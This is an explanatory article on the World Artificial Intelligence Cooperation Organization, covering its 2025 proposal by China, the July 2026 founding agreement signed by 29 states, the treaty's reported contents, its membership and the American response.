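# The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and its founding agreement of July 2026

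## How a Chinese proposal became an international organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body for cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI), with its headquarters in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 states, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO is to be a permanent body of member states, separate from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly meeting and trade exhibition that Shanghai has hosted since 2018. WAIC lasts a few days, and companies and researchers attend alongside officials.

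The conference and the organization are nonetheless closely connected. Chinese leaders used WAIC to propose the organization in 2025 and to announce its creation in 2026. The agreement was signed the day before the 2026 conference, which ran from 17 to 20 July, but the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) lists the agreement among the conference's major outcomes.

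### What an intergovernmental organization is

States create an intergovernmental organization by agreement, usually a treaty, and the states that accept the treaty become its members. The World Health Organization is one example. The treaty sets out the organization's purpose, who may join and how members make decisions. A permanent staff, called the secretariat, continues the work between meetings. Companies, universities and charities may advise the organization or send observers, but usually governments hold the votes. Some organizations can make decisions that bind their members, while many can only convene, advise and help them.

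In a draft study, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, roughly measured how far fifteen international arrangements for governing AI had taken shape. They gave each arrangement one point each for having a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

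Declarations score low on this scale. They state what governments believe or intend, but they have no staff or money, and a government that loses interest can stop citing them. Summit series, in which governments meet, issue a statement and hand the agenda to the next host, score slightly higher. Guey and colleagues gave two points each to the AI summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

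A regulator, unlike a declaration or a summit, has legal power over the firms or people it supervises. It can demand information, forbid a product or impose a fine. The European Union's AI Act, which has enforcement authorities, scored the full five points. China's account of WAICO includes no such powers. Three days after the signing, the Xinhua reporters 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, described the organization as a platform for exchange and cooperation. They wrote that members would remain free to work with third parties and would face no "unnecessary" constraints on their development of AI. The word "unnecessary" leaves some room for other constraints, but the reporters mentioned no inspections or penalties.

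### From a declaration to a proposal

WAICO's official history begins in 2023, when Xi Jinping, China's president, put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. Its opening passage, which appears in the Chinese government's *Contribution by China* (2025) to a United Nations (UN) commission on science and technology, presents AI as a source of both great opportunities and risks that are hard to foresee. According to the passage, states should therefore give equal weight to development and security, reach consensus through dialogue, and build open, fair and effective governance mechanisms.

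Several observers have since traced the organization to the Initiative. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, identifies two of the Initiative's principles as the groundwork: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Initiative had no institutional machinery. Guey and colleagues class it as a declaration rather than an organization and give it one point out of five.

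Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent body on 26 July 2025, in his speech at the opening of that year's WAIC. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) puts the audience at over 1,000 senior representatives from more than 40 countries and international bodies. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions at the event as a whole. Ministerial-level officials from over 30 countries took part, as did Amandeep Singh Gill, a UN under-secretary-general, and Dilma Rousseff, the president of the New Development Bank.

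At the same conference, China released a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan was another declaration, separate from the proposed organization, though the two shared an outlook. Its stated principles are benefit to the people, respect for sovereignty, an orientation toward development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. Guey and colleagues read the plan as centered on sovereignty, development and openness. That seems fair, although the list also includes safety.

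China's stated reasons for wanting an organization have changed little since then. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), citing unnamed sources, presented the proposal as an exercise in multilateralism and a response to the Global South, a loose political term for developing countries, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The sources said these countries had called for help in closing the divide in digital technology and AI, and named Shanghai as the tentative headquarters. Officials quoted in Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* defended the choice by citing the city's "first-mover advantage in AI". The government invited all countries that were "sincere and willing" to join the preparatory work.

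The body's design remained vague. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, which used the abbreviation WACO, described a platform for governments, technology companies, academic institutions and international organizations, and said the details of its charter were "still under wraps". The July 2026 agreement founded an organization of governments, so if that description reflected Chinese thinking at the time, the plan later narrowed.

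### A year of preparation

Xi presented the proposal on 1 November 2025, at the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea. He said he hoped the organization would provide public goods in AI through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. According to Fudan University, this was the first time China's top leader had formally put the idea to a multilateral summit. APEC's membership extends well beyond China's usual partners and includes the United States and Japan, neither of which signed the founding agreement in July 2026.

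According to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), work on WAICO sped up after China and Zambia promoted AI capacity building at UN headquarters in New York. Capacity building means training, equipment, research ties and advice that help a country develop or use AI itself. The evidence for this link is thin because it comes from an AI-generated summary that Caixin offers "for reference only" and that gives no date for the New York event, though Zambia did sign the agreement in July.

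At a Beijing press conference on 17 June 2026 about a white paper on global governance, the Chinese government said it was accelerating the establishment of the organization. Much still seemed undecided. CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, described Shanghai as the tentative headquarters. Fudan University, drawing on Xinhua, said preparations for WAICO would continue and mentioned WAIC in July, but not a signing. In a draft dated June 2026, Guey and colleagues found that the organization had "a name, a host city, and a statement of purpose", and gave it one point out of five, the same score as the 2023 declaration. Governments signed a founding treaty 29 days after the press conference.

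It is unclear how the signatories arrived at the agreement's text. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the ceremony, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial ...* (2026), does not identify the drafters or the governments that China consulted, and neither do Xinhua's reports from the same week. No published draft or record of a negotiating conference has come to light, though the signatories' archives may hold both.

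China must have shown the text to at least 28 other governments before 16 July, because ministers do not normally sign treaties that their governments have not read. Guey and colleagues mention reports of invitees from several regions, but note that no official roster existed in June. This evidence is equally compatible with a text that many states shaped together and a Chinese draft that the others accepted more or less as it stood. The difference matters for judging WAICO because the Chinese foreign ministry lists "extensive consultation" among the agreement's principles. A record of the negotiation would be the most direct evidence that China had practised it.

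### The signing and Xi's announcement

Wang Yi, China's foreign minister and a member of the Communist Party's Political Bureau, signed for China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names five of the other signers. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister. Kazakhstan's, Zhaslan Madiyev, is also minister of AI and digital development, while Thongsavanh Phomvihane of Laos and Mohammad Ishaq Dar of Pakistan are also foreign ministers. Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto, its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in the president's office. South Africa's representative was its science minister, Blade Nzimande, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026).

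The people the ministry named were senior, though none was a head of state or government. The ministry may well have named only the most senior, and it gave no ranks for the rest. Those named held portfolios in diplomacy, digital policy, economics and science, which suggests that the signatories do not all regard WAICO as the same kind of undertaking.

Guterres attended, along with representatives of other countries and international organizations. The ministry's wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the 29 countries include China, but the list of members that SESEC compiled shows that they do. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, relaying Reuters, gives the same date and number, so the basic facts do not rest on Chinese official sources alone.

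Xi announced the creation of WAICO the next morning, 17 July, in his keynote speech at the opening of WAIC. He called it a major move by China to answer the Global South and "an important milestone in the history of AI development" (李, 2026, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*). He also urged countries to oppose the overstretching of national security in AI, and pledged training and other aid to developing countries. Guterres, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand also spoke at the opening, though Thailand had not signed the agreement. Tokayev offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global.

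Xinhua went further than Xi and described WAICO as the world's first intergovernmental organization to deal with the opportunities and challenges of AI. That claim needs qualifying because a group of mostly advanced economies launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and Guey and colleagues credit it with four of their five institutional features. But its founders tied membership to human rights and shared democratic values, so it was never open to every state. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that none of the established bodies Guey and colleagues examined combined membership open to any state, without a test of political values, with an agenda centered on development.

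It is also doubtful that the organization fully existed when Xi announced it. At a press briefing that day, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China would work with the founding members to get it running as early as possible (董 2026, *外交部：将推动世界人工智能合作组织尽早启动运转*). 孙 and 周 wrote that the signed text laid a political and legal foundation for the organization's "formal establishment", which they treated as still to come. SESEC noted that WAICO had yet to settle its leadership. By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, but the ministry's spokesman still spoke of preparations to set the organization up (曹 and 孙 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

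## What the founding agreement says

The Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is WAICO's founding treaty. According to 孙 and 周, it covers the organization's purpose, principles, functions, structure, decision-making procedure and membership. The fullest summary comes from SESEC, whose sources include a copy of the agreement at the Digital Watch Observatory, a website that tracks digital policy. This section draws on that summary and on shorter ones by the Chinese foreign ministry, Xinhua and others, not on the treaty's articles themselves, so the agreement may cover subjects that the summaries omit.

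The agreement is a binding treaty, unlike the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The clearest sign is that China ratified it. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for China's legislature between its yearly sessions, approved the agreement. Chinese law requires this step for treaties and important agreements but not for statements of principles. The committee's one-sentence decision attaches no conditions. The agreement takes effect when its requirements for entry into force are met.

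A government can comply with a binding treaty without changing anything at home if the treaty only sets up a body that organizes training and meetings. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, discusses WAICO in the context of the rivalry between the United States and China, and remarks that becoming the world's "norms-setter" for AI is "no small feat". An organization can set norms by issuing binding rules or by offering guidance that governments choose to copy. The summaries strongly suggest that WAICO will offer guidance, though several clauses that could change this conclusion remain unreported.

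### Purposes

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to ensure that AI develops "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC, in a more detailed summary, says WAICO is to close the global digital and AI divide, create an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI development, reduce risks, and promote AI that is secure, ethical and trustworthy.

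The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), which brings together communications authorities from former Soviet states, published a shorter list the day after the signing. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) names wider cooperation under the principles of the UN Charter, greater access to AI technologies and services, and the promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. Six RCC members signed the agreement.

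These versions agree fairly well, but none of them defines the main terms, including "fair" and "safe". In much writing on AI ethics, fairness concerns the people a system makes decisions about, such as two loan applicants with the same income and different surnames. In SESEC's summary it seems mainly to concern states, because "fair" and "non-discriminatory" describe the environment in which countries develop AI. China has raised a similar concern about US controls on exports of advanced chips, which it calls an attempt to keep technological dominance. A government could support one kind of fairness and do little about the other.

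A purposes clause has legal effects even when its terms are vague. Governments and courts use it to interpret the rest of the treaty, and an organization that acts outside its purposes can face a challenge. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful, given their effects on health. The court declined to answer in 1996 because it found that the legality of using such weapons was outside WHO's functions.

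WAICO is unlikely to meet that problem often, because "global governance on artificial intelligence" could cover school software, chip supply or the control of very capable models. But a wide purpose only settles which subjects the organization may take up, not whether members must obey it on those subjects. The ministry uses the verb "ensure", but the organization could not deliver that much unless other clauses gave it power over governments or companies.

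### Principles

The ministry names three guiding ideas: the purposes of the UN Charter, a people-centered approach, and "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". SESEC adds respect for national sovereignty and for the diversity of civilizations.

Article 1 of the UN Charter lists its purposes, which include peace, friendly relations and international cooperation, including cooperation on respect for human rights. Article 2 lists its principles, which include the sovereign equality of states and a rule that the UN may not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The ministry's English summary mentions only the purposes, while SESEC mentions both. If SESEC is right, a member could cite the Charter when it objects to WAICO's involvement in its domestic policy.

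Respect for sovereignty would help that member even more directly. It mostly limits the organization. A government that wanted to keep its own rules on data or online speech could argue that WAICO had promised not to interfere with them. 孙 and 周 report a similar commitment, writing that members will uphold sovereign equality, mutual respect and joint building through consultation.

Chinese diplomats use the phrase about civilizations to mean that societies have different histories and values and that none should impose its model on the rest. Applied to AI, the phrase could support work on languages that current AI models handle badly, but a government could also use it to defend censorship as part of its culture. As SESEC summarizes it, the clause is compatible with both uses.

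"Extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" is also an established formula. China has long used it for the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure lending and construction abroad, and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated it when he discussed WAICO on 9 November. No summary mentions an amount or schedule for "joint contribution", whether in money or expertise, or a consequence for members that give nothing. The summaries also mention no right or complaints procedure under the people-centered principle that a person harmed by an AI system could use.

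### Functions

There are two different lists of WAICO's work in circulation, one of which describes the functions in the agreement. According to the RCC, the main functions are harmonizing technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting an open-source ecosystem. The India's World explainer *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, written with AI assistance, lists the same three and adds capacity building and coordination with UN processes.

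The other list is of priorities. 孙 and 周 obtained it from unnamed officials, and SESEC repeats it:

- Capacity building comes first. WAICO is to use policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research to make AI technologies and services easier to obtain, so that developing countries benefit equally.
- WAICO is also to match supply with demand. It would bring together countries with complementary resources, promote "AI+" projects (the Chinese term for putting AI to use across industries and public services), and encourage members to build open-source ecosystems together.
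- The last priority is support for the UN, including work on the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement of UN members on digital cooperation, and on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

Matching supply with demand is the least familiar of these. A health ministry might want software that reads chest X-rays, while a university or company in another member state has a suitable model. WAICO could introduce them, help with testing and perhaps find money for a trial. It would then be partly a development agency and partly a trade office. Matching appears only among the priorities, so it may be a plan for using the treaty, with no clause of its own.

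Standards, by contrast, come first in the RCC's list of functions but are missing from the officials' priorities. A technical standard is an agreed specification, for example of how a program should record that an image came from an AI model, or how two AI agents should identify themselves to each other. Harmonizing standards means bringing competing specifications into line, which allows products from different makers to work together (interoperability).

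Most international standards are voluntary, but they gain force when a parliament writes them into law or a ministry buys only products that meet them. WAICO could therefore influence members' rules considerably without the power to issue rules itself. The officials may have left standards out because they were describing early projects, or because governments wary of new rules would accept training more readily. Either way, if the RCC's summary is accurate, the Council can take up standards later without amending the treaty.

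The Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, a Chinese body whose analysis appears in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, attributes much more to WAICO. It credits the organization with coordinating rules on classifying the risks of large models and on the transparency of algorithms. It also describes a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure, and joint work on detecting deepfakes and responding to cross-border AI attacks. The ministry, Xinhua, SESEC and the RCC mention none of this. The institute was comparing China's approach favorably with that of the United States and may have been describing what it expects WAICO to become, so its list is poor evidence of what the 29 states signed.

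### The Council and the Secretariat

SESEC describes two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. This is simpler than the structure of WHO, which has an assembly of all its members, a smaller executive board and a secretariat. SESEC mentions no assembly, so every WAICO member probably has a seat on the Council. If seats were limited, the rule for filling them would matter greatly to small members such as Lesotho.

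孙 and 周 confirm that the agreement contains a decision-making procedure, but the summaries do not give the voting rule. If the Council decides by consensus, any member, including China, can block a proposal, and strong rules become unlikely. If it decides by simple majority, 20 of the 38 founding members could outvote the rest once all had joined, and China could lose. Votes could also be weighted by financial contribution, as they largely are at the International Monetary Fund. That would favor China, whose economy is by far the largest in the group.

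The reported principles suggest, but do not prove, how members will make decisions. Sovereign equality suggests one vote for each state, and the stress on consultation suggests consensus. But the UN Charter puts sovereign equality first among its principles and still gives five states a veto in the Security Council.

How WAICO will choose the head of its Secretariat is also unreported. The post could be powerful, because a Council of ministers or ambassadors would meet only occasionally, while permanent staff would draft its papers, select trainers and decide which suppliers to introduce to which governments. Whom the secretary-general answers to would depend on whether all the members elect that person for a fixed term or the host government picks them.

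The same question applies to the ministry's description of WAICO as "independent". At a minimum, the word means that WAICO is legally separate from the UN and the Chinese state, so it can hire people, sign contracts and own property in its own name. Independence in daily work requires further rules, such as Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. A similar rule would matter for WAICO because it is based in the country that proposed it, but the summaries do not mention one.

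The Council may grant observer status to "any non-member state and intergovernmental organization", in SESEC's words. The United States, India or the African Union could therefore follow WAICO's work without joining, if the Council agreed. SESEC does not describe what observers may do. In most organizations they can attend and speak but not vote.

Companies, universities and charities do not fit that description of an observer, but they might still take part through the subsidiary bodies and working groups that the Council can create as needed. Useful technical standards would be hard to write without the engineers who build the systems. The Council or its procedural rules would determine who may sit in these groups and whether outside experts could do more than advise.

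### Money

None of the official summaries identifies who will pay for WAICO. Governments usually finance an international organization through assessed contributions, voluntary contributions, or both. Assessed contributions are shares that members owe under an agreed scale, often based on national income. A member decides how much to give as a voluntary contribution and can often choose which project it funds.

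Assessed contributions would require members to pay. Under the UN Charter, a state two years behind on its payments can lose its vote in the General Assembly. Voluntary funding would cost poorer members nothing, but it would give the largest donor more say over which projects go ahead. China would most likely be that donor, although it would probably also pay the most under any scale based on income. The choice would affect how independent the Secretariat could be, however the treaty describes it.

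India's World lists sustained funding among the factors that will decide whether WAICO becomes consequential. The agreement supplies four of the five features on Guey and colleagues' scale, at least on paper, but there is still no good evidence of the fifth, a budget. The Zhongjiao institute describes a "dedicated fund" that would help to provide one, but gives no sum and names no contributors.

### Disputes, amendments and withdrawal

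The summaries do not cover how members settle disputes, amend the agreement or leave. Treaties that establish international organizations usually have clauses on all three. Where they do not, general treaty law, most of it codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, provides some default rules.

A state may withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give twelve months' notice. Governments that joined WAICO mainly for training would have good reason to want an express right to leave.

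By default, an amendment to a treaty binds only the states that accept it, which protects members. Many organizations have replaced this with a stricter rule. Amendments to the UN Charter, for example, bind every member once two-thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified. If WAICO has a rule of that kind, a large enough group of members could later place new duties on the others, even if the 2026 agreement imposes few. The amendment clause may therefore matter more to a cautious government than anything in the statement of purposes.

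An international court can hear a dispute between states only if they have consented. Some treaties include that consent in a clause that lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice. China has often entered a reservation to such clauses when ratifying treaties, as it did with the 1979 convention on discrimination against women. Its decision to ratify the WAICO agreement contains no reservation. That would fit a treaty that leaves disputes to negotiation, but it is weak evidence because some treaties forbid reservations.

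### Could WAICO require a member to change its AI law?

The reported provisions can be sorted into duties, powers and aims. A duty is something a member could fail to perform, a power allows the organization to act, and an aim describes a result without obliging any particular state to bring it about.

| Reported provision | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial, safe and fair AI; closing the AI divide | Aim | Guides how members read the other clauses |
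| Respect for sovereignty and diverse civilizations | Principle | Mainly limits the organization |
| Capacity building and support for open source | Power | Lets WAICO run programmes, with no set amount |
| Harmonizing technical standards | Power | Lets WAICO work on standards, with unknown force |
| Admitting observers and creating working groups | Power | Belongs to the Council |
| Carrying out Council decisions | Duty | Falls on the Secretariat |

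The only duty in the table applies to WAICO's staff. The full treaty very likely places some duties on members too, such as paying contributions or respecting the immunity of officials, but these would concern how the organization is run.

Suppose WAICO's Council adopted a standard requiring a label on every AI-generated video, and Kenya, a signatory, did not require this by law. WAICO could compel Kenya to act if the treaty required members to regulate AI in a certain way. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the European Union, has drawn up an AI convention with clauses that do this. Under the text circulated by the Council of the European Union, "Each Party shall apply this Convention" to relevant uses of AI by public authorities and by private actors working for them. Each party must also address the risks from other private actors and file a declaration on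 the matter. A state that ignored those risks would be in breach. No summary of the WAICO agreement reports a comparable requirement.

The Council might instead have power to bind members by its decisions. SESEC's phrase "decision-making body" does not settle this, because such a body's decisions need not all be binding. The UN General Assembly sets what each member must pay towards the budget, but its resolutions on most other subjects are recommendations. Similarly, a WAICO decision to admit an observer would take effect at once, while a decision on video labels would probably be advice to Kenya's parliament. For that decision to be binding, the treaty would need a clause giving the Council authority over national law, which would be hard to reconcile with the principle of sovereignty. It would also be odd for officials not to have mentioned such a clause when they assured governments,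 through 孙 and 周, that joining would bring no unnecessary constraints.

So the answer is almost certainly no, unless an unreported article provides otherwise or members later amend the treaty. Kenya might adopt the label anyway. Its officials could learn the standard on a WAICO course, and its ministries could buy software that already applies it. A donor could also make the standard a condition of a grant, and Kenya would then have to weigh the money against its freedom to set a different rule.

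## The 29 founding signatories and the states that stayed away

Twenty-nine of the UN's 193 member states signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. In its account of the ceremony, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names only six of them: China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. The table below follows the fullest published list, from SESEC, but omits the eight countries that SESEC marks as having joined after the ceremony.

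| Region | Number | Signatories on 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | 13 | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Africa | 10 | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Latin America | 4 | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
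| Europe | 2 | Belarus, Serbia |

SESEC has no role in WAICO, so its list needs checking against other reports. The list includes all six countries that the ministry names and five more from a Reuters report, AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026): Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela. India's World adds Cambodia, Kenya, Malaysia, Myanmar and South Africa. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which relays Caixin, adds Cameroon and Ethiopia. Lesotho Tribune's *Lesotho joins WAICO as founding member* (2026) confirms Lesotho, which the Chinese embassy in Maseru congratulated on signing.

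That makes 19 of the 29 signatories. The other ten names (Algeria, Congo, Kyrgyzstan, Mozambique, Nicaragua, Oman, Senegal, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Zambia) come mainly from SESEC's list. Reuters' count supports that list, with the same totals of ten African signatories and twelve Asian ones besides Russia. The totals could match even if a name were wrong, though one or two such errors would change little in what follows.

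### How well the label "Global South" fits

Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South, and 26 of its 29 signatories are developing economies under the classification that the UN's trade and development body uses for its statistics. It treats most of Africa, Asia and Latin America as developing and Europe as developed, so the exceptions are Belarus, Russia and Serbia. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from a Central European think tank, is therefore nearly right in placing all 29 in the Global South.

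Only 22 of the signatories belong to the Group of 77 (G77), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN. Belarus, Russia and Serbia are again outside, as are Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and China. China works closely with the group but does not consider itself a member.

The label is more misleading if it suggests that the whole Global South has joined. Only about one in six of the G77's more than 130 members signed on the day. The developing countries that did not sign include India, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico, Egypt and the Philippines, each with more than 100 million people.

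The founders are also very unequal. China has nearly half of their combined population and is the only founder whose companies compete closely with American ones in building the most capable AI models. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, and asks how WAICO will balance building those capabilities with setting standards. Most governments would come to WAICO mainly to receive help, while China would come mainly to give it, so their shared status as developing countries is little guide to how they will deal with each other.

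### Overlap with BRICS, the SCO and ASEAN

Many of the signatories already meet in other groups. BRICS, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, is a group of large emerging economies. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is a security and economic group that China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in 2001. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is the main regional body in Southeast Asia.

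| Group | Signed on 16 July | Did not sign on 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| BRICS: 6 of 11 | Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa | Egypt, India, Iran, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| SCO: 8 of 10 | Belarus, China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | India, Iran |
| ASEAN: 5 of 11 | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Brunei, Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste, Vietnam |

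The BRICS total includes Saudi Arabia, which BRICS lists as a member but which has never clearly confirmed joining. Iran, Brunei and Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement soon after the ceremony.

The overlap is strongest with the SCO, which is unsurprising because China and Russia lead it and its secretariat is in Beijing. Sixteen of the 29 signatories belong to at least one of the three groups. China also brought in thirteen states that belong to none of them: eight African states, three Latin American states, Oman and Serbia.

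ASEAN members split almost evenly on signing, and the split does not follow their disputes with China. Malaysia signed despite its maritime dispute with China, while Thailand, which has no such dispute, did not sign.

According to India's World, Beijing plans to expand WAICO through BRICS and the SCO. India could make that difficult because it belongs to both groups, which decide by consensus, and it held the BRICS chair in 2026. China can recruit the groups' members one at a time, as it did in July, but neither group can formally endorse WAICO without India's agreement.

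### Why countries signed: five cases

The governments that signed had good reasons to want help with AI. India's World notes that most developing countries lack the computing infrastructure, advanced chips, data and trained people needed to build leading models. An Asian diplomat told Reuters, as relayed by The Next Web, that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity building, and that it portrays itself as speaking for countries left behind in AI. This explains why WAICO might appeal to poorer countries in general, but not why Kenya signed and Nigeria did not.

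Each country's other commitments and its choice of representative give some further clues to its reasons. These clues are weaker evidence than a government's own explanation, and they may be incomplete.

**Kazakhstan** seems to want an active part in the organization. President Tokayev offered to host a regional office, which would bring staff, visitors and some influence over regional projects. In June, a month before the signing, Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica, a US-led programme of cooperation on AI, chips and critical minerals. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need. It has long tried to stay on good terms with Russia, China and the West, and signing the agreement seems to continue that policy.

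**Indonesia** sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, which suggests an interest in trade and investment. He has also led Indonesia's bid to join the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and he negotiated with Washington over tariffs in 2025. Indonesia became a full member of BRICS that same year. Given his work on the OECD bid, Indonesia's signature on the WAICO agreement probably does not mean it chose China over the West.

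**South Africa** sent its science minister, Blade Nzimande, which suggests an interest in research and training. It also had less reason than most countries to fear that joining a Chinese-led body would damage its relations with the United States. The United States had boycotted the G20 summit that South Africa hosted in November 2025, and President Trump then said that South Africa would not be invited to the next one.

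Kenya is harder to place in either camp. The United States designated it a major non-NATO ally in 2024, which makes it easier for Kenya to buy American arms. Brazil and Pakistan hold the same status. That year Kenya also became a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes, alongside the United States, Britain, Japan and others. India's World predicts that states will increasingly "forum shop", or pick the venue that best suits each purpose. Kenya appears to be doing so already, using the network for testing advanced models and the new organization for training and equipment.

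Serbia has been a candidate for European Union (EU) membership since 2012. Its free-trade agreement with China took effect in 2024, and that December it hosted a ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in Belgrade. Serbia, Brazil and Senegal all belonged to the partnership, so three of WAICO's founders had already accepted the partnership's conditions on human rights and democracy. If Serbia enters the EU, it will have to apply the EU's AI Act. WAICO membership would not prevent this as long as the organization has no power to set members' laws.

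In all five cases, signing committed the government to little, because the agreement seems to impose few duties and a state that signs can still decide not to ratify. A signature is therefore good evidence that a government saw some possible benefit in WAICO, but it does little to show that the government agrees with China about how the world should govern AI.

### Absent is not the same as opposed

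No EU member signed, nor did the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore or any Gulf monarchy except Oman. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* sums this up as "No Western country signed on", which is true if Serbia, which did sign, is not counted as Western.

A state may be missing from the list because it turned down an invitation, decided to wait, or never seriously considered joining. Many of the absent governments still sent representatives to the conference. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, WAIC drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations. The figure combines the two, but even if 40 were organizations, at least 33 countries would have attended without signing, more than the 29 that signed.

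China's foreign ministry says representatives of other countries also watched the signing, but does not name them. These guests did not have legal observer status in WAICO, because the Council that grants it did not yet exist. Their presence shows interest, or perhaps just courtesy to the hosts.

### The American response

The United States came closest to open opposition, and its general position predates the agreement. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The Next Web reported that the United States argued at a UN dialogue on AI the week before the signing that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs.

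This objection applies to regulators, and WAICO does not appear to be one. A commercial objection fits better. India's World reports that at an AI summit in New Delhi earlier in 2026, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the administration wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from chips upward. An organization that introduced dozens of governments to Chinese suppliers would work against that aim even if it never made any rules.

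A month after the signing, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had endorsed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June, a looser group than the roughly two dozen members of Pax Silica (The Next Web, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, 2026). In the draft, the department warned them that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations (Reuters, via The Jerusalem Post). The draft did not mention China, but an unnamed US official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

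Kazakhstan prompted the letter. In mid-August it was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and Reuters reported that this had caused alarm in Washington. The demand would have required little change from most of the other recipients. *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (Lazarus, 2026) names Japan, Australia and South Korea among the recipients, and none of the three had signed the WAICO agreement.

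The draft is evidence of what some American officials wanted, and weaker evidence of US policy. It was undated, Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the text would change first, and the State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The draft also cannot explain why countries stayed away on 16 July, because the Reuters report appeared four weeks later, though Washington may have made the same point privately before then.

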